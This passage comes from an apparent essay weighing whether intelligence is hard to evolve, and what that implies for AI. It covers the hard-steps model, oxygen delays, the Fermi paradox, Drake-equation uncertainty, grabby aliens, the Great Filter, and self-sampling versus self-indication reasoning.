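The stronger reason to think the five steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues point out that this could also be because the first lineage to make a change kept others from making it, or because other lineages made it too but left no trace.

Charles Darwin thought that life does not keep arising from chemicals because existing organisms exclude it. In a letter quoted in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026), he wrote that today such matter "would be instantly devoured or absorbed". Oxygen from photosynthesis later made a new start even less likely by destroying the kind of atmosphere in which life had begun.

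Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff worked out in detail how exclusion could operate in one case. Organisms evolved two separate ways of getting energy from light, one using chlorophyll and the other a pigment called retinal. Both are ancient, and no third has appeared since. The chlorophyll machinery is bulky but gets a lot of energy out of weak light. The retinal machinery is a single small protein that wastes more of the light but yields more energy for its size when light is plentiful. In their model, chlorophyll is better below about a tenth of full sunlight and retinal above it, which roughly matches where each is common in the ocean. A third system would start out crude and, at every brightness, face a competitor that evolution had already refined, so it could arise many times and fail each time.

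This explains well why there is no third system, but the two successes already showed that living on light is not astronomically hard to evolve. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that the origins of life and of complex cells may also be easier than they look, but they have no comparable calculation for either, and competition may not have worked the same way in those cases. Mills and colleagues cite the biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle, who dismissed as "ecologically naive" the idea that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove all their near relatives to extinction.

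The case for lost evidence comes mainly from the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij. In 2006 he compared innovations that seem to have evolved once with those that evolved repeatedly, and found that the unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old. He thought this almost certainly reflected gaps in the evidence, which make it harder to tell one origin from several the further back we look, according to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*. He also examined recent innovations known to have evolved repeatedly, such as a tooth on the shell that some sea snails use in hunting. Among the groups with a fossil record that had evolved such an innovation, 50% to 75% had five or fewer species. Groups this small can easily die out, and a billion years later nobody would know they had existed.

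The age pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. The time before 540 million years ago makes up almost nine-tenths of Earth's history, so finding four of the five candidates there is unsurprising. Many repeated innovations, such as teeth and wings, are also parts of animals, so they cannot be older than animals. Vermeij's comparison would give much the same result if the ancient innovations had been harder.

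Complex cells have acquired photosynthesis from bacteria at least twice, though biologists long thought it had happened only once. The chloroplasts of plants and most algae descend from a bacterium that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired photosynthesis separately, from a different lineage of bacteria, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, whereas the older merger has led to more than 500,000 species of land plants alone. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, Mills and colleagues argue, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise its fossils as a second origin. They suggest that some of the oldest fossils of apparently complex cells may come from other mergers of this kind, unrelated to the one that produced our own cells.

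*Paulinella* is evidence against Barrow and Tipler's claim that a second origin would be hard to miss, but it doesn't show that complex cells or life originated more than once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that a confirmed second origin would rule out extremely long waits. The possibility that one happened and vanished doesn't rule them out. Lost evidence therefore removes a reason to think the steps improbable, but it doesn't give a reason to think them likely.

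With animals, whether the step happened once or several times depends on how narrowly one defines it. At least four other groups, including land plants and fungi, also evolved complex bodies made of many cells, but only animals evolved them with cells that have no rigid walls and can swallow other cells.

### What each step had to wait for

If the steps were easy, something else must explain why they took so long. Mills and colleagues concentrate on oxygen. Until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, the atmosphere contained less than 0.001% as much oxygen as it does today. Oxygen then rose to a level usually estimated at 1% to 10% of today's, though it may have been as low as 0.05%. It settled near its present level only about 420 to 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed.

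| Step | What it needed | When Earth first provided it | When the step had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising meteorite impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 billion years ago | By about 3.7 billion years ago |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Perhaps seas cooler than about 70°C | Unknown | Before 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago |
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% of today's oxygen | By about 2.2 billion years ago | By about 1.65 billion years ago |
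| Animals | Perhaps 0.1% to 1% of today's oxygen | Disputed, but after the first rise in oxygen | By about 0.6 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53% to 59% of today's oxygen | About 0.4 billion years ago | Within the past million years |

The oxygen requirement for humans is based on the highest places where people live permanently. Open fires need more, about 88% of today's level, and a species with less oxygen than that could not smelt metal or run engines on fuel. Oxygen reached both levels at around the same time.

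The earlier entries are less certain. Chemical traces in ancient rocks suggest that the early oceans were hotter than 70°C, about the limit for the bacteria that produce oxygen. Many climate models instead estimate between 0 and 40°C, in which case something else must have delayed photosynthesis, such as too little land or fresh water. No one knows how much oxygen the first animals needed, either. In an experiment with snowflake yeast, clusters grew larger without any oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27%. A small amount of oxygen might therefore have delayed the evolution of large bodies for a long time. However, the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had whip-like hairs that could stir fresh water past them.

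The table is good evidence that humans could not have appeared in the first four billion years, but much weaker evidence about what happened once they could. As Mills and colleagues acknowledge, a suitable environment helps explain when an innovation appeared but not how. They also note that when the environment stops preventing an innovation, biologists generally expect several lineages to evolve it at about the same time. Each of their candidate innovations survives in only one lineage, so their model has to assume that other lineages were excluded or that the evidence of them was lost.

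Exclusion explains intelligence poorly, because as far as anyone knows there was no earlier technological species to block ours during the preceding 400 million years. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years, and therefore counts our origin as an unlikely step. He also describes an alternative, in which complexity requires a long series of innovations that each take time but lead predictably to the next. A fish cannot evolve into an ape all at once, and the hundreds of small, easy changes in between could take 400 million years.

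### Delays and luck together

The environment can cause long delays even if some steps are also improbable. Watson earlier estimated that there were four hard steps, and has since added delays to the model. He puts about half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing bacteria and the rise of oxygen, because gases and surface rocks kept using up the oxygen. He puts another billion or more between the first complex cells and the changes that made large animals possible. In his account, the descendants of those cells spread onto land and broke down rock, which drew carbon dioxide out of the air and helped to freeze much of the planet. This upheaval made animals possible.

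During a delay the next hard step cannot happen, so the steps have less time in which to fall at random. If the planet is habitable for a time *T* and the delays add up to *D*, the last of *n* hard steps comes on average at

(*nT* + *D*) / (*n* + 1)

We arrived four-fifths of the way through 5.7 billion years, which best fits four hard steps if there were no delays. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to between two and three. One of these is the origin of humans, which leaves one or two earlier steps, and Watson suggests photosynthesis and complex cells. But he accepts that a model with no hard steps is also defensible.

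Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested whether a wait for oxygen would overturn their conclusion that intelligence is rare. They assumed that backboned animals could not reach land until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until those animals reached land 340 million years ago. Both steps then look much quicker, and short average waits become more probable. Even so, the analysis still gives a probability of over 60% that a planet like Earth has less than a one in 10^12 chance of producing intelligence.

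Even if intelligence evolved soon after Earth's environment first allowed it, the average wait could still be very long, with Earth an extremely lucky exception. Suppose that intelligence became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another billion years. Among planets where it evolves within those 1.4 billion years, an arrival after 400 million years is only about 1.3 times as likely if the average wait is 400 million years as it is if the average wait is a trillion years.

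The figure of 60%, like the main result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, depends heavily on the longest waits they allowed. If no step could have an average wait above ten billion years, the chance per planet would have to be far higher than one in 10^12. Their result is a good reply to anyone who thinks the history of oxygen proves that intelligence is common, but it is not independent evidence that intelligence is rare.

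They also argue that a rival model must explain why so many steps took a time comparable to Earth's habitable period. If the steps had to wait for oxygen, we can still ask why a planet should take about as long to build up oxygen as its star takes to make it too hot. The astrophysicist Mario Livio has suggested that the two times are connected, because life on land had to wait for an ozone layer and the star influences how quickly one forms. Alternatively, oxygen may come too late on most planets, and observers live only on those where it came in time. Mills and colleagues accept this kind of selection effect, and allow that oxygen might never build up on planets with a different size or composition. If such geological changes are improbable, they are themselves hard steps in a planet's history.

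They think that, at least on Earth, the rise of oxygen was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, though it could have taken 100,000 years or hundreds of millions.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that the criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced the impact of a model of spreading alien civilisations that Hanson and others based on hard steps. Mills and colleagues themselves claim less for their criticism. Prokopenko and colleagues object that the five candidates leave out their own two thresholds, the genetic code and language. If they are right about why language was hard to evolve, more oxygen would not have made it easier.

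### Tests on Earth and elsewhere

Mills and colleagues propose two lines of research. Biologists could examine whether each candidate step happened only once and, if so, whether competition can explain why. Geologists could establish more exactly which conditions each step needed, including temperature, acidity and nutrients as well as oxygen, and when those conditions first existed. A step that followed soon after its conditions appeared would support their model, though a single quick success could still be luck.

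Telescopes could provide stronger evidence, because other planets are separate trials. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life will be rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If life starts easily but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard, many planets will have atmospheres like that of the early Earth and hardly any will have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on planets old enough to have accumulated it, and signs of technology should be common on even older ones.

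Watson predicts the opposite, that astronomers will almost certainly not find an oxygen-rich atmosphere produced by life. He suggests that finding one could refute the hard-steps model, but cautions that some planets may accumulate oxygen without life. Oxygen together with a gas such as methane would be more convincing evidence of life, since the two react and something must keep replacing them. However, his model would still work without photosynthesis on its list of hard steps, because complex cells and human intelligence could still be hard. Oxygen on many planets would show that photosynthesis is not extremely improbable, but it would not show whether anything there had a brain.

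## What the silence of the sky adds

If human-level intelligence evolves easily, it should have evolved on other planets too, because planets are common and chemistry works the same way everywhere. Yet astronomers have found no sign of it. People call this contradiction the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where is everybody?", but *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) credits David Viewing with first spelling it out, in 1975. The galaxy's rocky planets are about seven billion years old on average, so if technology usually takes as long to appear as it did on Earth, a typical civilisation should be about 2.5 billion years ahead of ours.

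The galaxy is more than old enough for another civilisation to have reached us. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about a million years. One ship visiting star after star would need 100 billion years to see a tenth of the galaxy's stars, but settlers can build more ships, and machines might build copies of themselves. If the number of ships doubled at each stage, 37 doublings would provide one for each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord report in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that most published estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around 10 million years. The galaxy is about a thousand times older. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 therefore concluded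 that it contains no other civilisations.

Astronomers usually organise such estimates with an equation that Frank Drake devised for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect at any one time:

*N* = *R* × *f_p* × *n_e* × *f_l* × *f_i* × *f_c* × *L*

Here *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f_p* is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n_e* is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life appears on a fraction *f_l* of the habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction *f_i* of the planets with life. A fraction *f_c* of intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for *L* years on average. The evolutionary argument for AI depends on *f_i*, but silence is evidence only about *N*, which also depends on six other numbers.

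### Why nobody has heard anything

Astronomers have detected no signals, and nobody from elsewhere seems to have settled here. An example from Crawford shows how different these observations are. Suppose that each of the first six terms in Drake's equation equals 1 and that civilisations last 1,000 years. Then about 1,000 exist now, one for every 100 million stars, and the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away, where our searches could easily miss it. But one new civilisation appears each year under these assumptions, so about 10 billion have appeared over the galaxy's history. It is much stranger that none of the 10 billion settled here than that we have heard none of the 1,000.

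Searches for signals have covered very little. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) cites estimates that compare the portion searched to a large bathtub of water out of Earth's oceans. According to Sandberg and colleagues, equipment like ours could pick up humanity's ordinary radio emissions from only about 60 light-years away. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, notes that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might extend this to about 650 light-years, still a tiny part of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. Searches for enormous engineering projects reach much further. One infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight, but a civilisation could be far more advanced than ours and use much less.

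Rahvar and Rouhani nevertheless treat the lack of signals as strong evidence. They reason that light takes up to 100,000 years to reach us from across the galaxy, so we should be receiving signals from any civilisation that broadcast within that time. But this is true only if the civilisation broadcast for long enough. If a civilisation 1,000 light-years away stopped broadcasting 50,000 years ago, its last signals passed Earth 49,000 years ago, when nobody here had a radio.

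Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, take this timing into account. In their model, a planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which its inhabitants can send and receive signals between stars. Planets can fall back to an earlier stage. They assume that we could detect any civilisation within 500 light-years, a region containing about two million stars. They then calculate the chance that a signal reached Earth during the past 65 years, and repeat the calculation for 100,000 combinations of assumptions about how long the stages last and how often life or civilisation collapses.

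The table gives upper bounds on the median chance of contact. The last column includes only scenarios in which planets take about 4.5 billion years to reach a Space Age, as Earth did, and the Space Age then lasts at least a century on average.

| Share of stars with a habitable planet | All scenarios | Earth-like timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| 60% | 0.416 | 0.054 |
| 10% to 60%, combined | 0.213 | 0.034 |

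If Earth's history is typical, we should expect to have heard nothing, even if many nearby planets eventually produce a civilisation. Silence is then only weak evidence that we are alone. If the chance of contact is 5.4%, silence is 94.6% likely, compared with 100% if nobody else exists. By Bayes's rule, silence therefore raises the odds that we are alone by a factor of only 1.06. Even when the chance of contact is 41.6%, the factor is only 1.7.

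These figures depend on ranges that Spahn and Teufl admit are arbitrary. No civilisation in the model spreads to other stars, and the Space Age lasts at most 10,000 years on average, so the results do not apply to civilisations that expand or survive for millions of years. The medians also do not show that in most scenarios contact is either very unlikely or close to certain. When 20% of stars have habitable planets, the chance of contact is at least 5% in every scenario where planets take less than about a billion years on average to reach a Space Age. Silence is therefore some evidence against intelligence evolving very quickly on most planets, but not against it evolving at the pace it did on Earth.

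### Why nobody has come

The absence of settlers seems to be stronger evidence, but it is partly an observation selection effect. As Crawford points out, we would not have evolved if another civilisation had taken over Earth long ago. Any species that evolves on its own planet will find that nobody took the planet first, whether the galaxy has seen two civilisations or ten billion.

We could exist even if others had settled around neighbouring stars or left a probe on the Moon, so evidence about these would be more useful. Hardly anyone has yet searched the Solar System for artefacts, but Crawford recommends it because an object can outlast its makers by billions of years, whereas we can hear a signal only if it is arriving now. He also suggests looking in lunar soil for microscopic grains of unusual alloys. A civilisation that mined its asteroids would produce a lot of debris, and starlight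 would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space, even if the civilisation never left its own planetary system.

Other explanations allow civilisations to be common. Under the *zoo hypothesis*, they are deliberately leaving us alone. Corbet prefers a more mundane explanation, that technology levels off not far above our own. Exploring the galaxy would then bring little new knowledge, and self-copying machines might endanger their makers. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that the galaxy contains about 100,000 such civilisations.

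Explanations like these work only if they apply to almost every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues note that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the paradox would hardly change. In Crawford's example, the remaining 1% would still be 100 million civilisations, and a single expanding one could have filled the galaxy. Crawford doubts that many independent civilisations would all leave us alone, as the zoo hypothesis requires. Corbet concedes that the weakest point of his own explanation may be its assumption that no civilisation sends out self-copying machines.

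### Civilisations that expand

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, build the selection effect into a model of the whole universe. They start from how early humans appeared. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and the hard-steps model strongly favours long-lived stars, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. In their calculation, over 99% of advanced life appears after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

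They explain our early date by supposing a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call *grabby*, expand steadily, last a long time, and visibly change the regions they control. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, a species like ours can evolve only before they arrive, so all such species will be early.

The model needs three numbers. Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps from Earth's history, with six as their middle estimate. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our date as a typical starting date for one. They infer the speed of expansion from our seeing none. If a civilisation a billion light-years away expands at a tenth of the speed of light, its light reaches us nine billion years before its settlers do (ignoring the expansion of the universe), which leaves plenty of time for a species to evolve here and see it. At 80% of the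 speed of light, the gap is only 250 million years. If expansion is fast, therefore, most species that have not yet been displaced see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and could meet our descendants in 200 million to two billion years.

If Hanson and colleagues are right, the empty sky is no evidence that we are alone in the universe. But we can't infer how often intelligence evolves from their estimate of roughly one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, because most intelligent species might never become grabby. If only one in a thousand does, intelligence is a thousand times as common as grabby civilisations. We should expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's past only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby, and one active now only if fewer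 than one in ten million do, assuming that each lasts a million years. Hanson and colleagues think such low odds would be a bad sign for humanity's future, but that isn't evidence that the odds are higher.

The model also assumes that the steps were hard, so it can't confirm that they were. *Solar Hegemony* offers a different explanation for our early date, arguing that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us, much as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predicted. Hanson and colleagues reply that such explanations assume advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Planets covered in ocean, for example, would avoid most of the problems that red dwarfs are supposed to cause. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would see the expansion, since machines might spread without changing how a galaxy looks. Hanson and colleagues also allow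 for this possibility. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders in the sky, but the lack of visible aliens would no longer show how fast they expand.

### Ranges instead of best guesses

The Fermi paradox also depends on how many civilisations we should have expected. People usually put a single best guess into each term of Drake's equation, and Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Each factor averages 0.1, so the best guess is one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. On that estimate, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make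 the product tiny.

They then did the same with the real equation, using ranges they thought reflected current knowledge. The average number of civilisations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. Before taking the silence into account, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

About 47 of the 52 percentage points come from uncertainty about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues set the median rate at one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Half of the probability therefore lies below one origin per planet, and nearly all of that half is so far below that the galaxy would be empty. The 47 points are a fair expression of ignorance about how life begins, but they aren't a measurement. Sandberg and colleagues note that raising the median ten-billion-fold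 makes little difference, because the range extends so much further down.

Different kinds of silence raise these probabilities by very different amounts. Finding no signals around 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%. The infrared survey of galaxies raises it to 66%, assuming an even chance that harnessing a whole galaxy is possible and that 1% of civilisations that try succeed. The absence of alien settlers raises it to 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to 85%. The 99.6% is probably too high, because our own existence guarantees part of the evidence behind it.

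In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) recalculated Sandberg and colleagues' figures of 52% and 38% and got 48% and 26%. The difference would arise if they had entered the 50 powers of ten as 50 powers of *e* (about 2.7), which is only about 22 powers of ten. The original figures do follow from the ranges Sandberg and colleagues chose.

Baak and Snoek's main objection is that the calculation ignores the one civilisation we know of. They exclude any combination of values that gives less than a 5% chance of even one civilisation in the observable universe. This lowers their own estimate of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, but still leaves a 32% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They rely on Daniel Whitmire's argument that past events can still be evidence. A coin that has landed heads many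 times in a row probably has two heads, even though the tosses are over. The coin differs from our case, however, because somebody would have been there to see it land tails, and nobody could have seen a universe without observers. Their result therefore depends on the disputed claim that our own existence is evidence, which the Self-Indication Assumption supports.

None of these calculations shows that intelligence is rare. Sandberg and colleagues let the fraction of living planets that evolve intelligence vary only between one in a thousand and one. When they take the silence into account, the estimate that changes most is the one they were least sure about, the origin of life. After the update for settlers, the median fraction of habitable planets with life falls from 0.64 to about 3 in 10^38, while the median lifetime of civilisations stays at about a million years. Had they been equally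 unsure about intelligence, their estimate for it would have fallen too.

### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson's idea of the Great Filter treats the silence as a question about which step is improbable. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, lists the nine steps:

1. The right star system, with organic chemicals and habitable planets
2. Molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
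3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Life made of many cells
7. Tool-using animals with intelligence
8. A civilisation that might go on to settle other stars, which is where we are now
9. A rapid expansion across space

If none of the galaxy's 100 billion stars has produced a ninth step, the chance of getting through all nine is probably below about one in 100 billion. A single step could be that unlikely, or all nine could be equally difficult, each with about a 6% chance of success (0.06^9 is about one in 100 billion). A silent galaxy is therefore compatible with intelligence evolving on almost every living planet, on one in 17, or on one in 100 billion.

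The limit that Rahvar and Rouhani derive from the silence on how long civilisations last has the same ambiguity. They assume a million Earth-like planets in the galaxy, each habitable for five billion years. If every planet produces a technological civilisation, those civilisations must last less than about 5,000 years on average for ours to be the only one now. If only one planet in a thousand does, the limit rises to five million years. The silence therefore limits only the product of how common civilisations are and how long they last.

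In a simpler version of the filter, silence only slightly raises the chance that intelligence is hard to evolve. This version has four barriers: the origin of life, complex cells, intelligence, and surviving and expanding afterwards. A barrier is hard if it could explain the silence alone, and each has an independent 50% chance of being hard. That gives 16 equally likely combinations, and silence excludes only the one in which all four barriers are easy. Intelligence is hard in eight of the remaining 15, so the chance that it is hard rises from 50% to 8/15, or about 53%.

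Even this assumes that we would certainly have noticed other civilisations if all four barriers were easy. If we had an even chance of missing them, the probability rises only to 52%. Different starting probabilities would change the numbers, but someone who already suspects that life hardly ever begins has even less reason to attribute the silence to the rarity of intelligence, because the rarity of life would already explain it.

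### What further discoveries could change

Discoveries about the other barriers would affect the result more than further silence would, because each barrier that turns out to be easy leaves fewer explanations for the silence.

| What we know | Chance that intelligence is hard |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting assumptions | 50% |
| The sky is silent | 53% |
| The sky is silent, and life begins easily | 57% |
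| The sky is silent, and both life and complex cells are easy | 67% |
| The sky is silent, and the other three barriers are all easy | 100% |

Finding life on Mars could therefore weaken the evolutionary argument for AI, since intelligence is the one of the four barriers that programmers are most likely to face too. But that life would have to have begun independently. Meteorites have travelled between Mars and Earth, so microbes with the same genetic code as ours might only show that life can travel. If we accept Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth, the chance that intelligence is hard already rises to nearly 57%.

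Telescopes may eventually also show whether complex life is common. Crawford notes that a planet like Earth could in principle produce technological species dozens of times over a billion years or more. If many planets have rich biospheres and none shows signs of technology, then something must usually stop complex life from leading to lasting technology, unless civilisations are hiding. But it would still be unclear whether intelligence rarely evolves, intelligent species rarely last, or both. In the illustration, each explanation would have a 67% chance of being true.

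Debris in lunar soil could help to distinguish these explanations for the silence. A grain of manufactured alloy from another star would show that intelligence had evolved elsewhere, even if its makers died out long ago. That would make it more likely that the sky is silent because intelligent species rarely survive or expand. If a thorough search found no such grains, that would be evidence that spacefaring species were never common. Intelligent species could still have been common if they destroyed themselves before reaching space or never built anything.

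## What our own existence can tell us

Carter's argument, and most of the calculations that build on it, treat the fact that we evolved as no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Whether this is right depends on how one should reason from one's own existence. Philosophers disagree about that, and the two leading rules give different answers even in a simple case.

### A coin and a thousand rooms

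Shulman and Bostrom introduce the rules with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if chance had picked you from all the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the group of which you consider yourself a typical member. Before you look at your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since the class has members either way. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only 1% of people are. The low number therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads is

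(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is evidence before you look at the number. You should favour each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it implies. A hundred times as many people exist after tails, so you should begin by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads. The low number then favours heads by 100 to 1, and the two effects cancel. Ten people see a low number whichever way the coin fell, so the probability of heads is

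(½ × 10) / (½ × 10 + ½ × 10) = ½

In his slides, Shulman gives an example that makes SIA look natural. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random phone number if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. Supporters of SIA regard existing as rather like getting a call. Supporters of SSA can reply that the people the show didn't call still exist and can notice that their phone didn't ring, whereas nobody exists before they are created.

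The rules disagree here only because God tosses the coin once. If he repeated the toss many times and everyone he created belonged to one reference class, half of the people in low-numbered rooms would have been created after heads, and both rules would give one half. But we can't observe many universes that differ in how easily intelligence evolves. As far as we know there is only one, so the choice of rule matters.

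### Applying the rules to evolution

If the reference class contains only beings with human-level intelligence, then under SSA, our having evolved doesn't help us decide between Non-hard Intelligence, where most living planets produce such beings, and Hard Intelligence, where one in 10^1000 does. This is because every member of the class comes from a planet where such intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. The argument assumes that the universe is large enough to contain such beings under both hypotheses. In a small universe, there would almost certainly be none under Hard Intelligence, so our existence would be evidence against it even under SSA.

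Under SSA, we must therefore rely on other evidence, such as clever animals outside our line of descent and the dates of evolution's major steps, but it helps only to a limited extent. For example, someone might start with a 50% chance that intelligence evolves easily and divide the other 50% equally among five possible obstacles: the origin of life, complex cells, the first nervous systems, the stretch from those to clever animals, and the stretch from clever animals to us. Crows and octopuses make the fourth obstacle unlikely. If we rule it out completely, the chance that intelligence evolves easily rises only from 50% to 56%. The chance of an obstacle in the evolution of nervous systems or brains, which programmers might also face, falls from 30% to 22%. Shulman acknowledges that under SSA the conclusion depends on the probabilities one starts with.

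Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom describe the procedure: assign probabilities to the possible worlds in the usual way, multiply each by the number of observers whose situation is indistinguishable from ours, and rescale so that the total is 1. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many such observers as Hard Intelligence, so its odds improve by that factor. If biologists found evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence, the odds would still be 10^976 to 1 against Hard Intelligence. A follower of SIA should then be willing to bet ten billion dollars to win a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

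Shulman calls this almost an a priori argument, because hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh it. But it does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because SIA counts only observers who see what we see.

### A late start and an empty sky

We see a planet that took more than four billion years to produce us. If intelligence usually evolved within 100 million years, there would be many more civilisations but very few on planets as old as ours. Suppose that intelligence takes a single step with an average wait of *b*. The number of planets where it appears around time *t* is then proportional to

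(1/*b*) × e^(−*t*/*b*)

This is largest when *b* equals *t*, so SIA favours an average wait of about four billion years, which Carter thought would be too great a coincidence with the Sun's lifetime. Between a four-billion-year wait and a four-trillion-year one, our date favours the longer by a factor of 1.6 under SSA, which looks only at planets where intelligence evolved in time. Under SIA, our date favours the shorter by a factor of about 350, because a shorter wait would mean many more planets with a civilisation of our age.

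We also see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence is common and civilisations tend to expand, one of them should have reached Earth before we evolved, and nobody would see the empty sky we see. SIA therefore favours worlds where intelligence is common but something stops civilisations from expanding. For example, the sky might be empty because intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, or because it evolves on one in ten but travel between stars is practically impossible. The second explanation implies 100 million times as many civilisations like ours, so under SIA, someone who initially gives it only a 0.1% chance should end up thinking it about 100,000 times as likely as the first. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* puts the frequency of civilisations under SIA at roughly the highest value that doesn't make the empty sky too unlikely.

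*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* calculates that if only one star in about 10^16 had ever launched machines that spread at a tenth of the speed of light, they would already have filled more than 99.9% of the universe. So if one star in 10,000 has had a civilisation, fewer than about one civilisation in a trillion can have launched such machines, unless we live in one of the few regions they missed.

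This makes the Great Filter more worrying. If the improbable step is not behind us, it is probably ahead, and it may be the destruction of civilisations like ours. *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) applies SIA, SSA and a third rule to the filter. All three imply that human extinction is a greater risk than people otherwise think, although SSA gives different results in some versions of the model. Shulman and Bostrom also report an argument of Grace's about AI. Advanced AI should be good at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel, so if SIA implies that civilisations almost never travel between stars, it should also lower our confidence that anyone builds AI that powerful. SIA would then support the view that minds evolve easily, but make the most capable artificial minds seem less likely.

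### Simulated observers

Shulman and Bostrom think another consequence of SIA may make this argument irrelevant. Bostrom had earlier argued that an advanced civilisation could run enormous numbers of computer simulations of people like us. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* summarises the three possibilities that follow: humanity will very probably die out before it can run such simulations, civilisations that can run them almost never run many, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

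Anyone who doesn't accept SIA can think one of the first two possibilities is true. Under SIA, the third becomes almost certain even if its initial probability is small. Suppose there is a 1% chance that advanced civilisations create a trillion simulated people in our situation for every unsimulated one. Multiplying by the number of observers makes this about ten billion times as likely as a world with no simulations. Simulated people count as observers only if they have experiences, but under SIA even a small chance that they do is enough for the same conclusion.

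This reverses the earlier conclusion about the Great Filter, because civilisations must survive and expand to run simulations on such a scale. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. The lack of alien signals might also be a feature of the simulation and not of the universe outside it.

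Simulations also weaken SIA's support for easy evolution. Once a few civilisations have taken over most of the matter and energy that computers could use, more civilisations would add few simulated people. If one civilisation per galaxy is enough to do this, it makes little difference whether intelligence evolves once per galaxy or on every suitable planet. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that, even under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude harder to evolve than once per solar system. But it could not be so hard that most of the universe's resources go unused, which still excludes Hard Intelligence. People who accept SIA also have a separate reason to expect AI to be feasible, because advanced AI would make it easier to create huge simulated populations.

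### Objections to both rules

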